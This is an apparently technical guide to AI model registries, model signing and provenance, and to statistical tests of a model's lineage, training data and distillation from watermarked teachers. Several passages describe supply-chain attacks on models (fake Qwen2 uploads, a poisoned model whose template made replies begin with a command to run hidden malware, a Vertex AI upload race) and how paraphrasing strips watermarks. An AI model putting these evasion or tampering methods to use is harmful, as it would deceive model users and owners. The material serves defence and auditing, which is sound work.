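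When a developer fills in SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* field, the entry is free text that can include the training data and its source. Software can't reliably follow a link inside a paragraph of text, so a company that uses SPDX should give each dataset its own record and explicitly link that record to the model.

Model cards and datasheets are mainly for human readers. A model card describes a model's intended uses, performance and limitations, and a datasheet describes how and why someone assembled a dataset. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft, proposes standard templates for both. The only field either template requires is identifying information, which must be enough to tell whether a given model or dataset is the one described. The draft recommends documenting a dataset's provenance, but information about a model's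 training is optional.

That is reasonable for public documents, because details that help a customer may also help an attacker or reveal personal information. It also means a company can't rely on its public model card as its registry entry.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published the most relevant government list in May 2026. Its 50 elements, in seven groups, include hashes for models and datasets, a model's lineage, and a dataset's origin, licence and labelling steps. The list has no element for approvals or retirement. Its elements on inputs and outputs cover things like data types and whether the model handles text or images, but don't mention log-probabilities or limits on calls.

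| Format or list | Identity | Parent and training data | Weakness for a security claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP CycloneDX | Identifier, which can include a commit hash | Ancestors and datasets, as separate components if wanted | Examples omit hashes for parents |
| SPDX | Software package record | Explicit links possible; training details in free text | Training details optional |
| Templates from Amironesei and Dunietz | Required | Recommended for datasets, optional for models | Public documents leave out confidential details |
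| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group | Hashes for models and datasets | Lineage, origin, labelling and synthetic-data methods | No approvals or retirement |
| CISA | Hash and algorithm | Links between components | No fields specific to AI |

A company can use either bill-of-materials format to record the model's origins, but it should keep approvals and deployment history in the registry itself. CycloneDX has announced a version 2.0 that allows a signed attestation of conformity with a standard to be a separate document. This could eventually give auditors a standard way to receive some of the remaining evidence.

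### What registry software leaves to the team

MLflow's version numbers, links to training runs and stored run parameters cover only part of the entry above. The MLflow checklist has twelve required fields, including an owner, a dataset fingerprint, the training commit, a risk tier and a planned retirement date. Under the checklist, teams should decide on their fields before registering the first model and reject entries that leave a required field blank. A fresh installation therefore probably won't collect all twelve.

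Even the twelve fields are too few to support a security claim. The checklist's table of fields makes the link to a predecessor optional, although elsewhere the checklist requires one for every version. For claims-sorter, that link is the only way to find out that version 2 inherited the poisoned letters. The insurer would also have to add the parent's hash and licence, the interface profile and a dated history of the champion alias.

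The checklist recommends that nobody be able to overwrite a registered file, and that the registry block a deployment until the required approvals exist. The checklist is partly promotional, and a company that follows it still has to configure its own system. An auditor can check the configuration by asking an engineer to try to overwrite a test model's file, then to try to deploy the model without approval.

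Each added field makes a registry more work to maintain, and MLflow warns that teams often abandon a registry if they start with more than 50 columns. The G7 list alone has 50 elements. Automation can reduce the work. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a commercial catalogue that collects available metadata from the model's source and from training logs, lets staff edit some fields and exports the result as CycloneDX or SPDX. Software can record hashes, commits and times more reliably than people can, but somebody still has to write down where the letters came from. A team should also check that any dataset fingerprint its software computes covers the whole file, since a hash of a sample of rows would miss changes elsewhere.

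### How complete published records are

Public documentation often doesn't include enough information to fill in the parent-model field. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) started with 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, and selected the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran an OWASP tool that gathers each model's public information into a CycloneDX record and scores the record's completeness out of 100.

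The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7. These scores make the records look better than they are, because 20 of the 100 points are for basic fields, such as the format's name and version, that every record contained. The individual fields are more informative than the total scores.

| Information in the generated record | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| At least one dataset | 39.4% |
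| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Description that was more than a placeholder | 0.2% |

Almost every record had something in the description field, but only 211 of the descriptions were meaningful. A check that counts filled fields would have passed nearly all the records, so an auditor who samples registry entries should read what the fields contain.

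Some of the gaps probably come from the tool. None of the 97,940 records had an entry for intended use or training information. Some publishers very likely wrote about these subjects, so the tool may have missed the text or put it in another field. The percentages are better evidence of what software can extract automatically than of what publishers have disclosed.

The study also covers only public models. Internal registries could be much better, because companies can record details they would never publish, or worse, because outsiders rarely see them. A record that names a dataset may not identify the exact file, so at most 39.4% of the records in the study could support a hash-based query.

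A company choosing a parent model is more likely to find one that names its dataset if it looks for a model with a research paper. Erfan and colleagues found that 65% of models linked to a paper named a dataset, compared with 35% of the rest. Nearly one model in five had no licence, dataset or paper in its record. If the insurer built on one of those, it could record the parent's hash and publisher but would have to mark most of the parent's history as unknown.

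## How registry records are signed and protected from alteration

The hashes in the claims-sorter entry are useful only if nobody has replaced them. Someone who swaps a model file can compute the new file's hash and paste it into the registry so that the file and the entry match again. To prevent this, the insurer can sign its records and keep proof of each signature in a log that the registry's administrators cannot rewrite.

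### One root hash for four files

Besides its weights, claims-sorter needs a configuration file that describes its architecture, a tokenizer file for splitting text into tokens, and a list that matches each score to a label. The registry's hash for version 1, 7c41…e09b, covers only the weights. If someone swapped "urgent" and "routine" in the label list, the service would send urgent letters to the back of the queue, but the weights would still match their recorded hash.

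A Merkle tree protects all four files with one value. It combines their hashes in pairs until only one remains, the root. Here is an example with two-digit hashes, in which a left hash $L$ and a right hash $R$ combine as

$$(3L + 7R) \bmod 100$$

which means keeping the last two digits of the sum.

| Item | Original | After someone edits the label list |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 41 | 41 |
| Configuration | 17 | 17 |
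| Tokenizer | 68 | 68 |
| Label list | 26 | 93 |
| Weights and configuration combined | 42 | 42 |
| Tokenizer and label list combined | 86 | 55 |
| Root | 28 | 11 |

Editing the label list changes its hash, the combined hash above it and the root hash. The hashes in the other half of the tree stay the same, so nobody has to hash the weights again.

Two-digit hashes would be useless in practice. After editing the label list, an attacker could add spaces to the tokenizer file until its hash was 45, which would bring the root back to 28 after about a hundred attempts. With SHA-256 it would take around $2^{256}$ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

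A Merkle tree also allows short proofs. To prove that the label list belongs to root 28, the insurer needs to supply only the tokenizer's hash, 68, and the left-hand value, 42. Anyone with the label list can hash it to get 26, combine 68 and 26 to get 86, then combine 42 and 86 to get 28. In a tree with a million items, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

Hashing a large model takes time. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. The paper's software, which hashes models on the graphics chip, was up to 269 times faster than the ordinary method. A company that often restarts its servers may need that speed so that its engineers aren't tempted to turn the check off.

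### One signature for the whole set

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published OMS, a format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). The signing software lists every file and its hash in a manifest, then makes one signature over the whole manifest. It stores the signature in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, suggests adding a root hash so that other records can refer to the whole model by one value.

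Signing each file separately would be weaker. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), people could then mix signed files that were never meant to work together. An attacker could pair version 2's weights with an older label list, and every signature would still be valid. With a single signature over the manifest, even a missing file makes verification fail, as Red Hat demonstrated by deleting one configuration file from a signed model.

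Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that gets past such signatures by changing templates and other supporting files. Signing the full release and checking all of it when the model runs would prevent the attack.

### Keys that last ten minutes

A digital signature uses two keys. The signer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A company that uses one private key for years has to guard it for years, because a thief could sign anything in the company's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login. For claims-sorter, the steps would be:

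1. The training job logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub or Google.
2. The signing software creates a new pair of keys in memory.
3. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate linking the public key to that identity. Evertrust, a vendor's technical guide, puts the certificate's life at roughly ten minutes.
4. The software signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature and certificate with the time.

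The certificate soon expires, but an auditor can use the log's timestamp years later to confirm that the job signed the manifest while the certificate was valid.

The log is a Merkle tree that only accepts additions. Sigstore regularly signs the tree's root, and anyone who saved an earlier root can check that the old entries are still there and unchanged. A company can also search the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents this as a way to stop a rogue insider from releasing a model as if the company had signed it.

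According to Sigstore's *Security model*, a log entry is evidence that a piece of data existed before a certain time. The insurer could have used such an entry to date the limit for its extraction test. It would have written down a maximum recovered share and logged the document's hash on 8 March, the day before the test began, while keeping the document itself private.

A public log reveals who signs and how often, which a company may not want competitors to see. In *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), an interview study, practitioners valued the log for auditing, but six of them reported constraints in using it. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software that signs models in the OMS format, also works with a private log. A company that runs its own log should regularly send the root to someone outside, such as its auditor, because otherwise it could rewrite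 the log unnoticed.

### Attestations and SLSA levels

A signed manifest shows which files make up the model, and an attestation can add how the insurer produced them. The in-toto framework, an open standard, gives attestations a common structure with two main parts. The subject lists files and their hashes, and the predicate contains the claim about them. For claims-sorter, the subject would be the weight file with hash 7c41…e09b. The predicate would name run 118 and code commit 90ad3f1, and give the hashes of the parent model and the filtered letters. Test scores and bills of materials can go in the same structure.

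SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far others can rely on a record of how a piece of software was built. Build Level 1 requires that the record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign it, so that an outsider can't forge a record that points to the real project. Level 3 also requires that builds can't interfere with one another and that the code in a build can't reach the signing key (SLSA, 2026). Older descriptions, including the one in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), list a fourth build level that SLSA no longer has.

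Training resembles a software build, since code and data go in and weights come out. Sigstore has a separate project for producing SLSA records of models through GitHub's or Google's cloud services. An insurer that trains a model on an engineer's workstation could sign the result, but it couldn't claim SLSA Level 2.

### Signing early and checking late

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training produces it and checking the signature just before loading the model into memory. A gap between training and signing, or between checking and loading, gives an attacker a chance to alter the model, as researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed with Google's Vertex AI service.

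*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes how Google's upload software put models in a storage area with a predictable name, without checking who owned it. An attacker could claim the name first, receive the victim's model and replace it before Google's service read the file. The attacker had about 2.5 seconds to replace the model, and an automated program reacted in about 0.8 seconds. Google completed its fix in April 2026.

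If the registry had signed the model on arrival, it could have signed the attacker's file. A signature made at the end of training would not have matched that file, but the victim's serving software would still have needed to check the signature before loading the model, because the attack used a file format that can run hidden code when loaded.

Checking once after download isn't enough either, because an insider may alter the stored copy later. Gan and Ghodsi recommend checking before every use if possible, and cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models.

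### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (July 2025) reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* describes the feature as experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Google's Kaggle site that automatically signs models during upload, using the uploader's account. This is convenient but does not protect against changes made between training and upload.

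Users often have to take an extra step to check a signature. NVIDIA's software for running models automatically compares the checksums of downloaded files but leaves customers to check the signature themselves, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. Under NVIDIA's instructions, customers also download the certificate from the same catalogue as the model. An intruder who controlled the catalogue might be able to replace both, so a careful customer would save the certificate in advance and investigate any change.

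The customer must also specify whose signature to expect, because software that accepted any valid signature would accept a fake model signed by the person who made it. For this check, IBM's instructions give an IBM email address and IBM's login service.

*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports widespread impersonation of Alibaba's Qwen2 models. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. Requiring the real publisher's signature would expose such a fake, if the publisher signs its models.

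Other malicious models do come from the account they claim to come from. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes a scan of 3.27 million public model repositories that found five malicious models, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. Two of the files had a remote-control program for Windows hidden after the weights. On 26 November the publisher changed a template so that every reply began with a command to run the program. A user who accepted only the earlier file's hash would have avoided the command but still had the hidden program. The publisher could have validly signed both versions.

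### What a protected enclave adds

The signatures described so far come from software on machines the insurer controls. An engineer with full access to a server could therefore run one model and sign a statement about another. Gan and Ghodsi also assume that the machines that sign and verify are secure, and suggest using enclaves on graphics chips to relax that assumption.

An enclave is a protected area of a chip whose memory other programs on the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or change. In hardware attestation, the chip hashes the enclave's code when the enclave starts, then signs a report containing the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If that code then hashes the model before loading it and adds the result to the signed report, the auditor can compare the model's hash with 7c41…e09b. The auditor would then have evidence of what the insurer ran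 that doesn't depend on the insurer's own deployment record. An enclave could similarly attest to the code and data files used in training and the resulting weights.

The insurer would need suitable chips and a list of approved code hashes, and would have to revise the list with every software update. Encrypting data entering and leaving the enclave also slows the work by an amount that depends on the model and the hardware, so the insurer should time its own service with and without the protection. Training across many machines is harder to protect, because each machine and the connections between them must be secured. In 2025, CoSAI still listed combining model signing with confidential computing, the general name for this technology, as future work.

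The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken enclaves before.

### Stolen logins and hijacked builds

On 11 May 2026, attackers compromised 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source tools for web developers. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some in Mistral AI's namespace. These packages were software, not model weights, but the systems that train and serve models install packages the same way.

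SLSA explains how the attackers obtained valid attestations. They submitted a code change from outside the project, and a badly configured job ran it with the project's privileges. Their code planted altered files in a cache that later jobs reuse. When the real release job loaded the cache, the planted code read the job's login token from memory and used it to sign and publish malicious packages.

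The attestations correctly named the project, the build service and the release job, so checking these details would have revealed nothing wrong. Some reports described the attestations as Level 3, but according to SLSA, the build service did not isolate its builds, and a true Level 3 service would have blocked this route. An auditor should therefore ask what the build service guarantees and not rely on a claimed level. One clue in the logs was that the jobs that published the packages had ended in failure. An alert for jobs that publish a package but fail could have exposed the attack within minutes.

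The SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, had a similar cause. Intruders altered the software during the build, and SolarWinds then signed the altered version itself. CoSAI wrongly cites the attack as an example of a leaked signing key.

Three weeks after the TanStack attack, somebody used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish malicious versions of at least 32 packages. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that the attacker had bypassed code review and that the packages carried valid SLSA records. Short-lived keys didn't help in either case, because the attackers took over the login that produces the keys. Sigstore's *Threat Model* recommends two-factor authentication for every account that signs, and relies on monitoring to catch attacks that get past it. SLSA's newer Source Track records whether a code change went through the required review, so a customer who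 insisted on that evidence might have rejected the Red Hat packages.

An independent party can check ordinary software by rebuilding a package from its source and comparing the result with the original. This is harder with models because repeating a training run often gives slightly different weights, even without tampering.

### Valid signatures on the wrong version

On Hugging Face, a model's name begins with its publisher's account name. Unit 42 found that when a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register that account name again. A program that downloads the model by name may then receive a stranger's file. SC Media reports that the researchers found models with abandoned names in Google's and Microsoft's catalogues. OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* repeats the usual advice to refer to a specific commit and keep a copy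 in trusted storage.

The insurer's champion alias has a similar weakness. Version 1 of claims-sorter keeps its valid signature after retirement. If someone moved the alias back from version 2 to version 1, the service would load a correctly signed model that the insurer had withdrawn. The loading software should therefore check both the signature and whether the model's hash is on a current list of approved versions. Each alias change should have its own signed log entry with the old hash, the new hash, the time and the person responsible.

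### An administrator who can rewrite the registry

A database administrator could change the March recovered share from 75% to 45%, or move the approval date from February to after the test. If the insurer signed and logged the original record, the altered record will have a different hash and no matching log entry. The administrator might sign and log the new version, but its log entry would carry the date of the alteration.

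The protection fails if the same administrator runs the log and can rebuild it around the false entry. An auditor who saved the log's root before the alteration would notice that the rebuilt log no longer matches it. The administrator could also keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to customers, so readers need to compare the roots they receive. Sigstore's public log has monitors that do this. Sigstore warns that misbehaviour might go undetected if no outside party watches.

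Giving different people control over editing the database, signing records and running the log also helps, because falsifying an old entry without leaving a trace then takes several people.

### A signed statement can still be false

A signature shows who made a statement and that it has not changed since, but not that the statement was true or complete. Similarly, *Security model and considerations* from PyPI, the main public index of Python software, says that an attestation shows where a package came from, "but not whether you should trust it".

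An incomplete attestation can be hard to spot. The record of run 118 lists the 60,000 letters that the engineer gave the training program. If the program had also downloaded 5,000 letters from the internet and the record omitted them, the signature would still be valid. A build service that blocks internet access during training would prevent this omission, but not a false entry about where the letters in the file came from.

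Test results have the same problem. The insurer could commission five extraction tests and log only the one with the lowest recovered share. The log would prove the date of that result but would not show that the other four tests took place.

CoSAI's remedy for false claims is to hold signers accountable. Every claim has a named signer, so a customer who discovers a false claim can stop trusting that signer's other claims too. This deters lying only if someone can discover that a claim is false.

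## Checking lineage claims against the model itself

Parent models, training data and teacher models all leave statistical traces in a model, so some false claims about its origin can be detected. If the insurer had built claims-sorter on a different parent from the one in its registry, a valid signature would not reveal this, but comparing claims-sorter's weights with those of the registered parent might. The tests described here can check which parent a model descends from, what data it learned from, and whether its developer trained it on a rival model's answers.

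### Comparing answers with a suspected parent

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a fine-tuned model tends to continue a text the way its parent would. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test based on this tendency that needs only query access. The tester sends the same $T$ short random prompts to the suspect model and the candidate parent, then compares the first token of each answer. Prompts with an obvious continuation don't help identify the parent, because almost every model would answer them alike. The similarity $\mu$ is the share of prompts on which the two tokens match.

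A similarity of 42% means little by itself, since unrelated models also agree quite often. The tester therefore measures the suspect's similarity to several control models, which resemble the candidate parent but are known not to be ancestors of the suspect. For each control $i$, the null hypothesis is that the suspect is no closer to the candidate parent than to that control. The usual statistic for comparing two proportions, with $\bar\mu$ as their average, is

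$$z = \frac{\mu - \mu_i}{\sqrt{2\bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)/T}}$$

Suppose the suspect matches the candidate parent on 42% of 1,000 prompts and a control on 35%. Then $z$ is about 3.2, and chance alone would produce so large a gap less than once in a thousand tests. If a second control matches on 40%, $z$ is only 0.9, which chance would produce about 18% of the time. The tester has to reject the null hypothesis for every control, so this result is negative. A correction for multiple tests, called Holm-Bonferroni, keeps the overall risk of a chance error at 5%. With ten controls, the smallest of the ten p-values must be below 0.5%, and the limit then rises in steps to 5% for the largest. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.)

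Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections of public models. Precision is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of real descendants for which the test found the parent.

| Prompts per model | Models of 1 to 4 billion parameters: precision, recall | Models under 1 billion parameters: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100%, 81% | 95%, 56% |
| 1,000 | 99%, 86% | 94%, 68% |
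| 2,000 | 98%, 89% | 92%, 77% |

Using more prompts finds more descendants but also produces more false accusations. With 10,000 prompts, the gap between 42% and 40% would be significant ($z = 2.9$), even if it existed only because two developers had used similar data. The correction wouldn't prevent this error because it only limits errors due to chance. When the tester named a single suspected parent in advance, precision was close to 100%.

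### Choosing the control models

The controls should have the same purpose as the candidate parent but not descend from it. Suppose the publisher of letter-base suspects that a rival's letter-writing model descends from letter-base. If all the controls are general chat models, any two letter-writing models will look related. If one control descends from letter-base, it may match the rival's model as well as letter-base does and hide a real relationship.

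With only four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models. For the smaller ones, which included specialised medical and coding models, it fell below 10%. An auditor reading such a report should ask which controls the tester used and why before looking at the p-values.

The test also assumes that the suspect model's developer isn't trying to evade it, for example by adding noise to the outputs or training the model heavily on other data. It can also wrongly implicate honest developers. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its real descendant. Models can also give similar outputs without sharing any weights (*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, 2025). A student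 distilled from a teacher might do this, so similar outputs don't show whether somebody took the weights file or copied the model through its interface.

Merged models need a different procedure because they have several parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that repeatedly looks for a candidate more similar to the suspect than expected, sets it aside and tests the rest. The candidates set aside are the likely ancestors, and they include all the true ones with a chosen probability, provided those were among the candidates tested.

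### Evidence from training order and weights

Developers normally shuffle their training data, and a model memorizes text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. Kuditipudi and colleagues use this to test whether one model descends from another. The parent model's developer measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each text in a sample of the parent's training data, then correlates those probabilities with the order in which the parent was trained on the texts. Because that order was random, an unrelated model's probabilities are independent of it. Any significant correlation is therefore evidence of descent, and the p-value is exact whatever the data contains.

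The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but they add up over many texts. The p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models. The three descendants that the test came closest to missing had become much worse than their parents at predicting ordinary text. The test works best with token probabilities, although the researchers could also estimate these from text answers. Its main drawback is that it requires knowing the parent's training order, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of one harmless part of the training data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

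A tester who has both models' weight files doesn't need any training data. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares weights and internal activations to determine whether two models started from separate random weights. It correctly identified every related pair among the 210 pairs formed by 21 open-weight models. Because different weights can produce identical answers, a cheat can alter a weight file to hide its origin without changing the model's behavior. The paper therefore offers a second test that still works on disguised weights but, unlike the first, doesn't give exact p-values.

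Claims-sorter returns only an urgency label, so nobody could compare its next tokens with letter-base's through the interface. The insurer's auditor would have to ask for both weight files. The auditor could also check that the live service runs the registered version. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes methods that compare a service's responses with those of a reference model. The auditor could easily do this for claims-sorter by loading the file with hash 7c41…e09b on a separate machine, labelling 1,000 letters and comparing the labels with those from the live service. The same letter always gets the same label, so even one mismatch needs an explanation.

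### Replaying a training run

Checking a claim about training data requires more than the finished model. Proof of learning, an earlier idea, was meant to establish who had trained a model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains that the trainer saves the settings, the order of the data and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals during training. The verifier picks a few segments, retrains each from its starting checkpoint on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two never match exactly because of small differences between machines, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance.

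Researchers soon learned to forge these records. A forger can start from supposedly random weights that are already close to the final ones, or craft data that pushes the weights in the direction they need. They can also join the start of one run to the end of another and leave out what the second run learned earlier. Proof of learning also only had to resist forgers who spent less computing power than the real training took. A company hiding some of its data has already done the real training and may be willing to spend more computing power on forging the record.

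Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a stricter version called proof of training data. The trainer must compute the random seed from the data itself:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1), H(d_2), \dots, H(d_n), r\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the training records and $r$ is a number the trainer picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the records. Changing a comma in one letter would reshuffle all 60,000 letters, so a forger can't design letters to suit a known order.

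The verifier then looks for signs of memory. For a record $d$ and a checkpoint $W$,

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out records} - \text{loss on } d$$

If the model's average loss on unseen letters is 2.0 and its loss on one training letter is 1.7, then $M$ is 0.3. Choi and colleagues found that, on average, $M$ peaks at the checkpoint right after the model trains on a record, then fades. Fake checkpoints made by averaging two others don't show this peak. Runs that were glued together lack the fading memory of earlier segments, and their weights jump at the join. The test could also tell honest segments from ones where the trainer had secretly skipped some of the listed data. Sampling 1% of the records was enough, and the new checks took about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

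Undeclared data is harder to detect because the verifier can't test whether the model memorized records that nobody listed. But such data moves the weights further than the listed data would. When the researchers added 5% of undeclared programming code to one segment of a GPT-2 training run, the movement stood out, and retraining the segment confirmed it. A modest addition to a few segments would still go undetected, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning data doesn't exist before training starts. The verifier needs the data, weights, code and suitable hardware, which many developers would refuse to provide.

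The insurer is in an easier position because run 118 took only three hours, so an auditor could repeat the whole run several times to see how much the weights vary from run to run. An extra 5,000 undeclared letters, about 8% of the 60,000, would probably be detectable. Ten poisoned letters might change the weights less than switching to another machine does.

### Whether a particular dataset went into a model

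Membership inference on a single record is poor evidence that a model trained on it. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which most methods did little better than chance on the pretraining data of large language models. A model may assign high probability to a letter acknowledging a claim because it trained on that letter, or because it trained on a thousand others like it. Whether the model can recite the text isn't conclusive either, since models sometimes complete passages that weren't in their training data and fail to complete passages that were.

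Whole datasets are easier to test for, because faint effects on each record can add up. Dataset inference, which Kuditipudi and colleagues describe, compares a suspect model's performance on the owner's training records with its performance on similar records that the owner held back. The insurer could compare results on its 60,000 letters with results on the 1,000 it kept for testing. A model trained on neither set should do equally well on both, as long as the letters are of the same kind and period. The held-back set must stay private, because the suspect model's developer could train on it and remove the difference, and this makes it awkward to show the evidence to anyone else.

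The training-order test can also expose false statements about training data. The documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped says the model was trained on a deduplicated version of a public collection. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that its behaviour instead matched the order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$. The documentation may have been an honest mistake, and signing it would not have corrected the error.

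A rougher method is to guess the subject of the training data from a model's written output alone. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports 23 correct guesses out of 36 for small fine-tuned add-ons. With so few runs, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. That might justify asking a supplier some questions, but not rejecting its records.

### Marks that pass from teacher to student

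A model's owner can prepare for copying by putting a hidden pattern, or watermark, in its answers. In one common design, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" at each step, and the software makes green tokens slightly more likely. A student trained on the answers picks up a weaker form of the same preference. To test a suspect, the owner has it continue $n$ different texts by one token and counts the share $g$ that are green. An unrelated model should average 50%, and the p-value is at most

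$$e^{-2n(g - 0.5)^2}$$

If 54% are green, this is about 0.04 for 1,000 tokens and 0.000003 for 4,000.

Xu and colleagues strengthen the mark with the method behind antidistillation sampling, but here the aim is to identify the student, not to spoil it. A small stand-in model gives each possible token $t$ a probability $q_t$. If $G$ is the total probability of the green tokens, the adjustment is

$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbb{1}[t \text{ is green}] - G)$$

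With $G$ at 0.5, a green token with a probability of 40% gets a boost of 0.2, and one with a probability of 1% gets 0.005. The older method would boost both equally, which sometimes forces an odd word into the text.

In the most realistic setting, the owner saw only the student's text, and the student came from a different model family from the stand-in. The new method caught 55% of 100 students without flagging any of 100 clean ones, while the older one caught 24%. With only 100 clean students tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The marks also reduced the teacher's accuracy on school mathematics to 67% at this setting, roughly 20 points below the unaltered model's score in other experiments.

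Some watermarks avoid that drawback by changing only the source of randomness used to choose among suitable words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text that Anthropic adopted to comply with the EU AI Act's rules on marking AI-generated text. It works poorly on short passages, and on code and facts, where often only one word is right. It can't work on Claims-sorter's output, which is a single label.

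*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more sensitive way to find such marks in a student. The verifier collects the suspect's answers to 1,900 prompts, then has the teacher write answers under the real key and under 999 decoy keys. For each collection, the verifier computes the direction in which training on it would move the weights of a small, fixed model. After removing the directions that clean models share, the verifier ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's. If the suspect is innocent, the real key has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ranking first.

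Across 1,200 students of 24 types, the new method caught 79% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% when the watermark depended on a window of one token, compared with 29% for the previous method. With a window of three tokens, the new method caught 45% and the previous one 1.3%. Most of the students the new method missed had failed to learn the task, so an owner has little reason to worry about them.

### How a copier can remove the mark

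Chang and colleagues also tested detection when the copier alters the answers or the student. The figures below use the three-token window and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so a detection rate near 5% is no better than guessing.

| What the copier did | Students caught |
|---|---|
| Trained on the answers as received | 100% |
| Stored the student's weights at lower precision (8 bits) | 100% |
| Added reinforcement learning on mathematics | 100% |
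| Paraphrased the reasoning mildly | 90% |
| Trained further on clean multilingual mathematics | 21% |
| Trained further on clean code and science reasoning | 6% |
| Paraphrased the reasoning moderately | 5% |
| Paraphrased the reasoning aggressively | 0% |

Paraphrasing didn't make the student models less capable. Those trained on paraphrased reasoning scored above 77% on school mathematics, against 68% to 69% for those trained on the originals. A competent copier who knows about the watermark can therefore remove it by paraphrasing the answers with another model before training on them. Xu and colleagues report no paraphrasing test for their fingerprint, so its 55% figure applies to a copier who leaves the answers unchanged.

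Mixing in unmarked data weakens both methods. Chang and colleagues' detector did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training answers carried the mark, and caught over 90% of students once 75% did. If a copier drew equally on three providers with different keys, each key would mark at most a third of the training answers. The verifier also has to test the student on the subject it learned from the teacher. Students that had learned mathematics from the teacher were caught 95% of the time when tested on similar mathematics problems, but only 8% on programming and 4% on chat.

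These results look much worse than earlier ones. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites p-values below $10^{-30}$ for students tested on prompts they hadn't trained on. Chang and colleagues found that the older detector depends on exact token sequences recurring, and loses most of its power when the copier collects answers at a low temperature. A low p-value in one favourable experiment is weak evidence of how many copies a detector would catch.

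An owner can detect copying more reliably if the suspect's weights are public. *TextSeal* (2026) tests a student model by feeding it the answers it trained on and checking whether its predictions lean towards the marked tokens. The test caught 98% of Chang and colleagues' students, even after the further training on code and science. An owner normally doesn't have the copier's training set, but a provider that had identified the copier's accounts and kept the answers it sent them might have much of it. After moderate paraphrasing, though, testing with the original answers caught only 55% of the students.

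A positive result shows that marked text reached the student's training data, but not how it got there. The developer may have queried the teacher in breach of its terms, bought the text from someone else, or scraped web pages where users had posted the teacher's answers.

### Why a list of training data is so hard to prove complete

To test for descent, datasets or watermarks, the tester must first name a suspected parent, dataset or key. A positive result then contradicts any record that leaves it out. To prove a list complete, an auditor would have to rule out everything that isn't on it, including models and data the auditor has never heard of. A negative result rules out very little, because the tester may have sent too few prompts or chosen the wrong subject, or the developer may have paraphrased all the training text.

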